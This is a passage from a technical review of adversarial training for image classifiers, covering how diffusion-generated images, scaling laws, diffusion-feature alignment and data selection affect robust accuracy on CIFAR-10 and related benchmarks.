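|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
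| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 395 | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 20 million | 399 | 64.27% | 64.16% |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting disappears by the time the pool reaches 500,000 generated images. Without generated images, the network's robust test accuracy falls nine points after its peak and ends nearly 60 points below its robust accuracy on training images. As the pool grows, the peak moves towards the end of training and the decline shrinks, until early stopping makes practically no difference.

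Besides preventing the decline, using 500,000 generated images instead of none raises the peak by 8.4 points. Early stopping could not have produced any of that gain.

Beyond 500,000 images the gains are small. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the network, which they consider too small to make use of so many images. The length of training is another reason. In 400 epochs, the network sees a generated image 14 million times in all, so it cannot get through a pool of 20 million even once, let alone one of 50 million. Longer runs give larger pools a fairer test:

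| Epochs | 1 million images | 5 million | 20 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 63.35% | 64.05% | 64.27% | 64.53% |
| 800 | 63.96% | 65.53% | 65.66% | – |
| 1,600 | – | 66.34% | 67.14% | 67.17% |
| 2,400 | – | – | 67.31% | – |

(Batch sizes and mixing ratios differ between some of these runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.)

Increasing the pool from 1 to 5 million images adds 0.7 points after 400 epochs and 1.6 after 800. Going from 5 to 20 million makes little difference in the shorter runs but adds 0.8 points after 1,600 epochs. A further increase to 50 million adds nothing measurable at 1,600 epochs. In a run of that length, the network sees each image about three times with the pool of 20 million and little more than once with the pool of 50 million, so a few repeats seem to do no harm.

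More images and longer training help more together than separately. Without generated images, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 lowered even the best robust accuracy, from 54.57% to 53.13%. With 20 million generated images, accuracy kept rising up to 2,400 epochs. The million selected EDM images could replace 100 million older ones because a short run was enough to reach the target of 63.38%. To reach 67.31%, the same network needed more images and six times as many epochs.

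### The results at full scale

The larger WRN-70-16 reached 65.54% with a million EDM images and 70.69% with 50 million and 2,000 epochs. Gowal and colleagues had set the earlier record for this architecture without outside data, 66.11%, using 100 million DDPM images and the same batch size and number of epochs. Half as many images from the better generator gave 4.6 points more. With a million images and 400 epochs, EDM's advantage on this network was only about two points, so the benefit of better images did not shrink as their number grew.

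The best published model trained with outside photographs scored 66.58% at the time. A classifier trained with images from a generator that had seen only CIFAR-10's training set now scored four points higher. Each epoch still used 50,000 images and took no longer than without generated images, not counting the time needed to generate them. On CIFAR-100, the same network reached 42.67%, eight points above the earlier record without outside data. In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked this model first on CIFAR-100. The second-placed model, a modified version of it, scored 44.78% under AutoAttack, but a better-adapted attack reduced that to 42.25%.

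CutMix had added three points to the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 trained on the original images alone, but it lowered robust accuracy by half a point when Wang and colleagues combined it with a million EDM images. Four other augmentation methods also failed to beat ordinary cropping and mirroring. Gowal and colleagues had found CutMix compatible with generated images, so implementation details may matter. But stronger augmentation and generated images probably improve robustness in much the same way, in which case combining them will not give the sum of their separate gains. Compared with the CutMix result of 57.50%, a million EDM images added about six points.

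### How many originals to keep

With a million EDM images, the best training mix was 30% original images. With more than a million, 20% was slightly better. A classifier trained only on EDM images was more robust than one trained only on the originals, and the same was true of DDPM images.

Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the test with a vision transformer and the 50 million images that Wang and colleagues had released. This kind of network cuts the picture into small patches and computes how strongly each patch should influence every other. It has fewer built-in assumptions about images than a convolutional network and overfits easily on small datasets. Their ViT-B/2, which uses patches of 2 by 2 pixels, has 85 million weights, about a third as many as a WRN-70-16.

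| Share of generated images | Robust accuracy (40-step PGD) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 71.3% |
| 80% | 73.5% |
| 90% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 73.6% |

Training this network without any of the original images lowered its score by only 0.2 points, so the classifier hardly needed them once the generator had trained on them.

The pattern is similar for networks with mathematically guaranteed robustness. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) found that certified accuracy stopped improving at about 70% generated images for two such networks, and that generated images alone again gave better results than real images alone.

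### Outside photographs behind the generator

For CIFAR-10, the EDM generator was trained on no photographs beyond the training set. TinyImageNet provides a test of a generator trained on additional photographs. This dataset contains 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes, all taken from the much larger ImageNet. Wang and colleagues generated a million images with an EDM trained on TinyImageNet alone and another million, of the same 200 classes, with an EDM trained on all of ImageNet. They used each set to train a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs.

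| Generator | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (Gowal and colleagues) | 51.56% | 21.56% |
| EDM trained on TinyImageNet | 53.62% | 23.40% |
| Older diffusion model trained on ImageNet (Gowal and colleagues) | 60.95% | 26.66% |
| EDM trained on ImageNet | 65.19% | 31.30% |

The generator trained on TinyImageNet added 1.8 points, and the one trained on ImageNet added 9.7. The older generator, when trained on ImageNet, also did better than the newer one trained on TinyImageNet. The classifier wasn't trained on any ImageNet photographs from outside TinyImageNet, but the generator was trained on many and could not have produced the same images without them. If we count the real images used to train the generator, the 31.30% result belongs with those that used extra real data.

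This contrast probably overstates the effect of the outside photographs somewhat. The mixing ratios also differed, with 40% original images for the TinyImageNet generator and 20% for the ImageNet one. The TinyImageNet generator may also have been poor for reasons other than its smaller training set. CIFAR-100 also has only 500 training images per class, but a generator trained on CIFAR-100 alone helped far more. With its images, the WRN-28-10 was three points more robust than a WRN-70-16 trained with CutMix.

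Outside photographs can also influence the training data when researchers filter the generated images. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) trained their EDM generators only on each benchmark's own training set. They then discarded the 20% of generated images that scored lowest under a classifier pretrained on 940 million other images. This filtering probably affected the outcome less than training the generator on outside photographs would have, since it only removed images, but the resulting pool still depended on far more data than the benchmark's training set.

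### Learning from the generator's features

To remove noise from a photograph, a diffusion model has to compute intermediate values, or features, that describe what the photograph shows. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) trained small classifiers directly on these features without changing the diffusion model. They presented this as a way to get some robustness with little computation, though still less robustness than the best adversarially trained networks have.

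The method adds random noise to each test image, so the gradient changes every time, which can mislead an attack. Huang and colleagues re-tested one version with an attack that averages the gradient over many random draws, and its robust accuracy fell from 46.0% to 17.3%. They then fixed the noise and tested a simple classifier on EDM's features. This classifier resisted small changes better than an ordinary network but still needed adversarial training to be competitive at the usual limit.

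They therefore used the features as an additional target during adversarial training. For each photograph, the training algorithm computes the usual altered image x̂ and the classifier's features for it, h(x̂). It also adds a little noise to the unaltered photograph and passes it, along with its class label y, through the frozen EDM network to obtain the diffusion features d(x, y). The two sets of features have different formats, so a small trainable network g translates the classifier's features into the format of the diffusion features. The new loss term is

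L_DRA = − sim( g(h(x̂)), d(x, y) )

where DRA stands for diffusion representation alignment and sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The full loss is

L = L_AT + λ · L_DRA

L_AT is the TRADES loss, and λ is 1.2 in the experiments. Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that the classifier's features move towards those of a dog. The diffusion features still come from the unaltered picture, so the new term pulls the classifier's features back towards those of the cat. The classifier doesn't need the diffusion model after training. The extra step lengthens training on CIFAR-10 by only about 4%, because most of the time goes into computing the attacks.

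| Generated images | Network | Epochs | Without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WRN-34-10 | 200 | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 400 | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 2,400 | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| 20 million | ViT-B/2 | 500 | 66.41% | 67.68% |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 71.31% | 72.03% |

Alignment improved robust accuracy in every case, and it also improved clean accuracy. With a million images, it increased robust accuracy about as much as doubling the training length, which had raised robust accuracy to 63.96%. Alignment helped more against an attack the networks had not trained on. At an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, robust accuracy with a million images rose by 2.5 points.

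The 57.71% in the first row uses no generated images, but its features come from a generator, an EDM trained on the same 50,000 photographs. It is no better than the 58.09% that Rebuffi and colleagues reached in 2021 with CutMix and the same architecture, though they trained for twice as many epochs. The generator's images add far more than its features do. With a million of them, the smaller WRN-28-10 reached 63.35%. The gain from alignment seems to shrink as the number of generated images grows, falling from 2.4 points to between 0.5 and 1.3 with 20 million. The two methods are partly complementary, but with enough images a classifier can learn some of what it would otherwise learn from the features.

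On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues generated 4 million images to train networks already pretrained on other photographs. The generated images added 3.3 points to a vision transformer and 4.9 to a convolutional network. Alignment then added another 0.7 and 2.1 points, respectively.

Other targets worked less well. Features from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general-purpose image generator, raised robust accuracy with a million images by only a quarter of a point over the recipe without alignment, to 63.60%. An ordinary classifier trained on noisy pictures, with the same architecture as EDM's encoder, lowered it to 62.62%. On ImageNet, aligning with three well-known feature extractors that are not diffusion models made training collapse within a few epochs. Huang and colleagues suspect that features are useful targets only if they stay informative when the input changes, and a diffusion model has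 to learn such features to remove noise.

The transformer results are due more to the network and the length of training than to alignment. The baseline of 71.31% comes from Wu and colleagues, who had already outperformed the WRN-70-16 using the same 50 million images. When they trained the ViT-B/2 for 6,000 epochs instead of 2,000, it reached 72.52% without alignment. A larger transformer with 302 million weights reached 74.97% after 10,000 epochs. The 2023 images could therefore support at least four more points of robustness than the best WideResNet had achieved with them.

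### Is image quality the cause?

Huang and colleagues doubt that image quality is the main reason generated images help. They base this on measuring how many independent directions in a classifier's features matter for its decisions. They ran a principal component analysis of the features, kept only the few strongest directions, and counted how many a network needs to keep 99% of its clean accuracy and how many give the highest robust accuracy.

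| Training of the WRN-28-10 | Directions for 99% of clean accuracy | Directions for the highest robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 14 | 9 |
| Original images and alignment | 42 | 22 |
| With generated images | 11 | 11 |
| With generated images and alignment | 15 | 23 |

Generated images and alignment both make a network more robust, but generated images reduced the number of directions needed for clean accuracy, while alignment increased it. Robustness was highest when some directions were removed, perhaps because attacks exploit the weaker ones.

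Huang and colleagues suggest that fewer directions are enough because generated images are easier to classify than real ones, as Hu and colleagues observed. A generator may leave out the odd angles and cluttered backgrounds that make some photographs difficult, which could help a network learn the main features of each class more reliably. Huang and colleagues offer this as a possibility for further work, and counting directions in a few networks provides only indirect evidence for it.

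Wang and colleagues had concluded almost the opposite. They noticed that accuracy on the training images fell as the pool grew, and inferred that some of the generated images were hard to classify under attack. But accuracy would also fall if the images were easy and the network had too many of them to memorise.

Their experiments with sampling steps give both views some support. EDM pictures made in only five steps have an FID above 35 but still add 3.4 points, more than a third of the gain from the best pictures. Reducing the older model's FID from 10 to 3 adds less than one point. But going from five sampling steps to ten adds another five points. Quality seems to matter a great deal until the pictures are reasonably realistic, after which correct labels may matter about as much as further improvements in FID.

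Researchers can also improve properties of generated images other than realism. In an early version of *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Contrastive Guided Diffusion Process* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues steered a diffusion model during sampling to produce images more useful for adversarial training. Training on these images gave higher clean and robust accuracy than training on ordinary DDPM images. A direct test of the doubt raised by Huang and colleagues would compare two pools of images with the same FID and equally accurate labels, one easy to classify and the other difficult.

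## Scaling laws for data, model size and compute

In more than 230 training runs on CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues systematically varied image quality, the number of images and network size, then fitted a scaling law to the results. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of data it trains on. Language model developers use such formulas to plan how to divide a compute budget.

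### The training runs

The eight networks are WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million weights. The images come from seven generator settings. Five use EDM with between 5 and 20 sampling steps, so one generator supplies images of very different quality. The other two are PFGM++, a relative of diffusion models, and discriminator guidance (DG), in which a second network corrects a diffusion model during sampling. The FID ranges from 35.54 for EDM with five steps to 1.65 for DG.

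Bartoldson and colleagues generated 100 million images for each of four settings and 30 million for each of the other three. They trained on pools of 5 to 100 million images, each from a single setting and with no original images, and otherwise followed the recipe of Wang and colleagues.

Almost every image appeared only once in a run, so a run with ten times as many images was also ten times as long. The scaling law therefore cannot separate the benefit of new images from that of longer training. Experiments by Wang and colleagues did separate the two effects for one network.

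### A formula for the loss

The main formula has three terms:

L = A / N^p + B′ / D^q + E′

L is the TRADES loss on attacked test images, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first term is the loss due to the network being too small, and it shrinks towards zero as N grows. The second does the same for the number of images. E′ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images. Image quality affects two of the terms:

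B′ = B · (1 + FID)^(−0.28)

E′ = E · (1 + FID)^0.16

The fitted constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, p = 0.24 and q = 0.23. Lower-quality images raise the loss floor E′. They also lower B′, which means that adding more images of the same quality can remove less loss, so a lower B′ is not an advantage.

Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack with a straight line fitted to the DG runs:

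accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

The table applies both formulas to a WRN-70-16, which has 267 million weights.

| Images | FID | Size term | Data term | Floor | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.65 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 65% |
| 100 million | 1.65 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 71% |
| 100 million | 6.79 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 65% |

For this network, 100 million images with an FID of 6.79 help about as much as 10 million with an FID of 1.65. Further gains soon require much more data. Going from 100 to 200 million of the lower-FID images would add only about 1.2 points.

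The formula accurately predicted the losses for two generator settings that Bartoldson and colleagues had kept out of the fit. It works poorly for the worst images (FID 35.54), so they fitted a second formula for these, in which low quality limits how much additional images can help. Under this formula, increasing the pool from 5 to 30 million images adds nearly six points at an FID of 1.65 and less than half a point at 35.54.

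### Dividing a compute budget

Compute is measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations on numbers. For these networks,

FLOPs ≈ 7822 · N · D

The corresponding constant for language models is 6. The difference arises because adversarial training includes an attack and convolutional networks reuse their weights. An ordinary training update takes about as much compute as three forward passes, and an adversarial one about as much as 27. The ten attack steps account for 20 of these, the clean output that the attack needs for one, the outputs for the TRADES loss for two, and the backward pass that updates the weights for four. A convolutional network also applies each weight at many positions in the image, here about 145 on average, with a multiplication and an addition each time. Multiplying 27 by 145 and by 2 gives roughly 7,800. This constant excludes the compute needed to generate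 the images.

A larger network leaves less compute for images. For a fixed budget, N · D equals some number K, so D is K/N and the part of the loss that depends on the split is

A / N^p + B′ · N^q / K^q

Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

p · A / N^p = q · B′ / D^q

Since p and q are almost equal, the size term and the data term should be about equal too. Solving for N and D gives

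N = G · K^(q/(p+q))

D = (1/G) · K^(p/(p+q))

where G is (pA/qB′)^(1/(p+q)). Bartoldson and colleagues put the two exponents at 0.48 and 0.52. Doubling the budget should therefore increase both the size of the network and the number of images by about 40%. With the worst images it pays to spend more on the network. A simpler method, which follows the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, gives exponents of 0.73 for size and 0.27 for data in that case.

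In the table above, a WRN-70-16 with 100 million images has a data term nearly twice its size term. Wang and colleagues trained their record model in roughly this way, so by this measure their network was too large for the number of images used. A network half the optimal size takes only about 10% more compute to train, and the finished classifier needs less compute to run.

### The models trained with the law

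Bartoldson and colleagues then used the law to choose new settings, mixing one original image with every seven generated ones.

| Network | Weights | Image presentations | Distinct generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 (Wang and colleagues) | 267 million | 100 million | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 million | 349 million | 300 million | 93.11% | 71.59% |
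| WRN-94-16 | 366 million | 500 million | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The WRN-82-8 is less than a third the size of the previous best model and took about the same compute to train, but it scored 0.9 points higher. The fitted formula predicts a gain of only about 0.4 points from the better split. The rest may come from the larger pool, the newer generators or chance. The formula also had little direct support for this choice, because Bartoldson and colleagues had fitted it without networks of fewer than 100 million weights trained on more than 10 million good images. These networks had done worse than the formula predicts, but the WRN-82-8 result suggests that this was not a serious problem at 79 million weights.

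The paper gives the largest model's training data as both 300 million unique images and 500 million samples. Both figures are correct because the pool contains 100 million images each from EDM, PFGM++ and DG, and the network went through these sets 1.5, 2 and 1.5 times. An eighth of the images shown during training were originals, so the network made somewhat fewer passes through the generated sets than those numbers suggest, and each original appeared about 1,250 times. The run took about seven times as much compute as the previous best model, by the FLOPs formula, and gained three points.

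Another network trained only on the 300 million generated images, using each once. It reached 71.7% robust accuracy and 93.27% clean accuracy, beating the previous best model. However, it processed three times as many images in training as that model, counting repeats, and none of the other new networks trained for the same length, so the result does not show how much the original images would have added. It is consistent with the result from Wu, Song and colleagues, whose vision transformer lost only 0.2 points without the originals.

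Generated images alone are not always enough. Hu and colleagues found that their provably robust networks overfitted and became less robust when trained without the original images, although adding more generated images to the originals helped. In all of these cases, the generators had been trained on the originals.

### Is 73.71% still the best result?

RobustBench still ranked the WRN-94-16 first in April 2026. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on provably robust networks, also described it as the state of the art on CIFAR-10 in October 2026. One leaderboard entry, MeanSparse, has a higher AutoAttack score of 75.28%. It adds an operation to the same trained network that suppresses small variations in its features. An attack adapted to this operation reduces accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's score.

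The larger vision transformer of Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97%, which is higher than the best result listed on RobustBench, 73.71%, but RobustBench does not include it. If an epoch in that study is the usual 50,000 images, the transformer's 10,000 epochs come to 500 million presentations, as many as for the WRN-94-16. The transformer's training set had 50 million distinct images instead of 300 million. The two types of network need different amounts of compute per weight, so the comparison is not at equal compute. Still, it suggests that the WideResNets were not limited by a pool of 50 million images, and that the constants of the scaling law may be quite different for transformers.

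### The predicted plateau

If N and D are unlimited and the FID is zero, the loss falls to E = 0.48, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%. With images as good as those from DG, the lowest possible loss is 0.56 and the accuracy is about 84%. According to the formula, more images or a larger network could not raise accuracy further without a better generator.

Approaching 90% accuracy would take an enormous amount of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a classifier would need about 10^30 FLOPs to match human performance, even with unlimited perfect images. That is some 700 million times the compute of their largest run, and would take 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024 about 3,000 years. By the formulas above, that much compute would train a network of about 3 trillion weights on 45 trillion images, with an accuracy of nearly 89%.

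Such a long extrapolation is fragile. The predicted loss for the largest network and pool in the fit is about 0.73, far above the supposed floor of 0.48. The linear conversion from loss to accuracy also cannot hold everywhere, because it would give accuracies above 100% for losses below 0.34. The second formula, which allows for very poor images, puts the floor at 0.52 and so lowers the accuracy plateau to about 87%.

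The plateau is also partly an assumption, because both formulas contain a constant term and so must level off. The simpler method, which fits a power law to the lowest losses, has no such term. For 10^25 FLOPs and PFGM++ images, it predicts a loss of 0.50, compared with 0.61 from the main formula. On the same line, these losses correspond to 88% and 80%. The runs show clearly that each further point takes more compute than the last, but they are weaker evidence for a limit at 90%.

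### What people see in the attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for independent evidence of a limit by testing whether people could still recognise the attacked images. They used the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled the WRN-94-16. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions and then the clean ones, marking their confidence in each answer as low or high. GPT-4 also classified the attacked versions.

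Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones. If we assume they and GPT-4 would have been right about all 7,371 images the network classified correctly, they would average 90.46% over the whole test set and GPT-4 would score 85.31%.

The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants gave its original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most participants chose the same wrong class as the network. For example, the attack had made a horse look like a dog. The other invalid images were too unclear to recognise. Without the 727 invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%.

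This is a problem for the benchmark, since a classifier is hardly at fault for calling a picture a dog when people do the same. The size of the problem is much less certain. Three colleagues who know the dataset and the purpose of the study are a small and unusual sample, and they worked with images of 32 by 32 pixels, which are hard to recognise even without an attack. A stricter or looser rule for validity would also change the count.

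Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the human average is close to the plateau in their scaling law. The agreement may be partly luck, since the second formula gives a plateau three points lower. The human average also depends on the network under attack. Earlier work found that images made to fool a robust network fool people more often than images made to fool an ordinary one. Attacks on a more robust successor to the WRN-94-16 might therefore produce more invalid images, or different ones.

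### ImageNet

Bartoldson and colleagues tested only WideResNets on CIFAR-10, and they leave open whether network size and data should also grow together on ImageNet. Generated images had helped on ImageNet before, but usually less than on CIFAR-10. Five million generated images raised the scores of Gowal and colleagues' ResNets by less than a point.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, report a much better result, 71.54% under AutoAttack, after enlarging both the network and the set of generated images. (This is a different Wu from the one in the vision transformer study.) The loss began to oscillate during training, which led to overfitting, so they adjusted the training to reduce this.

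The abstract gives the score without stating the perturbation limit or whether the network was pretrained, so the figure is hard to compare with other results. At the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255, it would be among the best results so far, but at a smaller limit it would be less impressive. If the network was pretrained on web photographs, the result also depended on extra real data.

The closest comparison uses real photographs. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a billion-weight vision transformer trained on a billion web images, first with light pretraining and then with more intensive adversarial training. It reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the earlier record. Generated images would have matched a billion real ones if both studies used the same perturbation limit and the later study used no outside photographs, but neither condition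 is safe to assume.

### Networks with provable robustness

Classifiers whose robustness does not depend on the strength of an attack offer another test of the scaling results. Most recent ones are 1-Lipschitz networks, in which moving the input by some ℓ2 distance never moves the list of class scores by more than that distance. To change the decision, an attacker must close the gap m between the two highest scores, and the shortest way to do so is to lower one and raise the other by m/2 each. This moves the scores by m/√2, so no smaller change to the image can alter the decision. At the common limit of 36/255, or about 0.14, a gap of 0.2 is enough to prove that the classifier is robust on an image. This limit is small, since an attacker allowed the usual change of 8/255 to every colour value can move an image up to twelve times as far.

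Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, using proportionally more epochs for smaller subsets so that every network received the same compute. Certified accuracy rose logarithmically with the number of images, gaining about five percentage points with each doubling. When the results for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are combined, the curve is S-shaped. It is flat near chance level, rises steadily in the middle and flattens again as accuracy approaches 100%. Adding compute without adding images helped much less.

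The networks were large enough to fit their training images. With enough epochs and no augmentation, one reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training set, even for perturbations several times the usual limit. As with adversarial training, the robustness did not generalize to new images.

Prach and Lampert also construct a problem that needs far more data than the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. Every entry of an input except the last is +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination of these entries. The last entry is tiny, and its sign is the label. Without an attack, a classifier can get every label right from that sign alone. An attacker can set the last entry to zero, and the classifier must then rely on the rule, which it can learn only one combination at a time. If the number of combinations is at least 64 times the number of training examples,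 no learning algorithm can average 51% robust accuracy over all possible rules. Each additional entry doubles the number of examples needed, whereas in the Gaussian model the number grows only with the square root of the dimension.

Photographs are less extreme, but they contain faint signals of this kind. When Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most, only about 2% of the variation remained. An ordinary network trained on what was left still classified about 85% of test images correctly. A small perturbation can erase these faint signals, so a robust classifier cannot use them and has to learn from stronger ones.

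Generated images seem to help much less than real ones by this measure. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* compared pools of 1, 5 and 10 million EDM images at the same limit. The best network, a 1-Lipschitz design called LOT, scored 64.4% without generated images and 68.9%, 69.1% and 69.0% with the three pools. Going from 50,000 images to a million is more than four doublings, so real photographs might have added 20 points if the trend had continued. The first million generated images added 4.5 points, and the next nine million added almost nothing. Prach and Lampert, however, report that their trend extends to generated images. They usually trained for 3,000 epochs, while LOT was trained for 600 here, which may explain part of the difference.

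*LipNeXt* (2026), a provably robust design that scales to billions of weights, reports results with and without generated images in separate tables, so it is easier to see which gains come from the network. In *Raising the Bar*, the gain from generated images depended on how much worse the original network did on test images than on training images. SortNet, one of the designs tested, is normally trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network to prevent overfitting. At an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and with 6,000 epochs, generated images raised SortNet's certified accuracy by up to 5.3 points without dropout, but by less than 1.7 points with it.

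## Selecting a small part of the generated images, and their likeness to the test set

Pools of generated images have grown to hundreds of millions, but a small part of them may be enough. In the 400-epoch runs by Wang and colleagues, 500,000 EDM images gave a WRN-28-10 more than four-fifths of the gain from 50 million. Choosing the 500,000 images better might give the full gain.

In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) selected the generated images most similar to the benchmark's test images and found that training on a small fraction of the pool, such as 1%, can give robustness comparable to training on all of it. They argue that large generated pools contain near-duplicates of test images, so the benchmark scores of models trained on these pools may overstate how robust the models are on other photographs.

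### How similar, and 1% of what?

Pan and colleagues compare images by their features rather than their pixels. Such a comparison usually runs every image through the same trained network, which turns each into a list of numbers, and then finds the generated image whose list is closest to that of a given test image. Two photographs of brown horses facing left can be very close by this measure even if hardly any of their pixels match.

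The paper's abstract doesn't name the network or the distance, or give the accuracies or the size of the full pool. The pool's size greatly affects how surprising the result is. If the pool has 50 million images, 1% is 500,000, and Wang and colleagues got most of the benefit from that many without looking at the test set. If it has 1 million, 1% is 10,000, or one for every CIFAR-10 test image. Matching the full pool with so few would be remarkable, since even 50,000 EDM images had added little more than one point.

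Pan and colleagues also report that pools of generated images are significantly more similar to the test set than the original training images are. Generated data helped most on the test images that most closely resembled generated images.

### Does the likeness inflate the scores?

Even if nothing were wrong, the closest match to a test image would usually be a generated image rather than a training image, because there are so many more generated images. Suppose we added a million images to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, either new photographs or the output of a generator that reproduced the distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs perfectly. The closest match to a test image would be one of the added images about 95% of the time.

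A fair comparison needs equal numbers of training and test images, as in the closest-match test by Gowal and colleagues. In that test, DDPM images were closest to a test image no more often than to a training image, so they showed no bias towards the test set. Pan and colleagues attribute the likeness to random sampling on a very large scale and do not suggest a leak.

A generator trained only on the training images has no information about which photographs are in the test set, so its pictures should resemble the test images about as much as they resemble any other photographs collected in the same way. If so, the test score is a fair estimate of robust accuracy on such photographs, however closely the generated pictures match the test images. Sehwag and colleagues showed that robustness carries over from generated images to real ones when the two distributions are close. Any large pool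 of generated images whose distribution is that close to the real one will contain pictures similar to those in the test set.

The score could still be too high for two reasons. First, researchers choose generators and training settings partly by their results on the same 10,000 test images, so after many such choices, the selected combination may score slightly higher on those images than it would on new ones. Second, if the training set contains near-copies of some test photographs, a generator may produce more of them. A classifier trained only on the original images would also benefit from the near-copies in the training set, though perhaps less.

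Near-copies of test images are probably not the main reason why added images help. Carmon and colleagues removed every picture close to a test image from their outside photographs, and the rest still made the classifier much more robust. Their filter would have missed pictures with similar features but different pixels, but those are hardly near-duplicates, since a classifier is supposed to learn from examples such as a different horse in the same pose.

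The link between likeness and benefit also has an innocent explanation. Common kinds of image, such as a ship seen from the side against a blue sea, have many close neighbours in any large sample. A classifier should improve most on the kinds it gets the most new examples of, whether those are generated images or photographs.

Selecting the 1% of generated images behind the remaining result requires the test images. Nobody has the images a classifier will be given in use ahead of time, so the selection is a way to examine the benchmark, not a training method. The result also doesn't prove that the other 99% are dispensable. They may resemble photographs outside this test set, and a different test set would lead to a different selection.

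Someone could check this by dividing the test set in half, training on the generated images most similar to one half, and measuring robust accuracy on the other. If accuracy stayed as high as with the full pool, the selected images would be useful in general and most of the others unnecessary. If it fell, the full pool would be useful because it covers photographs that can't be predicted in advance.

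Pan and colleagues also claim only that a classifier trained on the most similar images is "comparable" to one trained on everything. If similarity to individual test images were the main source of robustness, we might expect the first classifier to do better, since it trains on each selected image about a hundred times as often. The result hints that similarity isn't the main source, but the evidence is weak because overfitting to a small pool could hide part of the advantage.

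### Robust accuracy on new photographs

The most direct evidence would come from test images collected after the original ones. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built such a set for CIFAR-10, called CIFAR-10.1, whose images differ slightly in distribution from the originals. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) used CIFAR-10.1 to guard against overfitting to the old test set. It reports that many models' ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 can be predicted linearly from their accuracy on CIFAR-10.

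Croce and colleagues repeated the comparison under attack, measuring the robust accuracy of RobustBench models on CIFAR-10.1, CINIC-10 (a larger collection with the same ten classes) and CIFAR-10-C (corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 images). The models remained robust on these datasets, and their scores correlated highly with those on CIFAR-10. High leaderboard scores are therefore unlikely to come mostly from overfitting to the CIFAR-10 test images.

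The comparison doesn't settle the dispute with Pan and colleagues, because it predates the classifiers trained on EDM images and does not treat models trained on generated data as a separate group. A high correlation also doesn't rule out modestly inflated scores. The models on the leaderboard differ by tens of points, so if those trained on generated images all scored two points too high, the correlation would hardly change.

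A better test would fit the line to models trained without generated images and check whether models trained with them fall below it on CIFAR-10.1. The strongest models are public, so this would only require running the attacks. Until someone reports such a test, the evidence supports only the claim that large generated pools contain close matches for most test images, as large pools of real photographs would. It does not show that these matches inflate accuracy on the test set.

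### Choosing images near the border between classes

A usable selection method must work without the test set. Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, look for images near the border between two classes. Attacking every image to find out how close it is would take too much compute. Their best method, LCS-KM, uses the features of an ordinary classifier instead:

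1. Train an ordinary WRN-28-10 on the 50,000 original images.
2. Run every generated image through this network and store its pseudo-label and its features from the last layer before the class scores.
3. Group the features into clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each image to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats both steps.
4. For each image, calculate how much further away the second-nearest centre is than the nearest one.
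5. Keep the images for which this difference is smallest, and add a random sample of the rest.
6. Train the robust classifier on the original images and the ones kept, using the TRADES loss.

Suppose an image is 5.0 units from a centre surrounded mostly by cats and 5.2 from one surrounded mostly by dogs. The difference is 0.2, so the method is likely to keep the image. An image at distances of 2 and 9 has a difference of 7, so the method can keep it only as part of the random sample.

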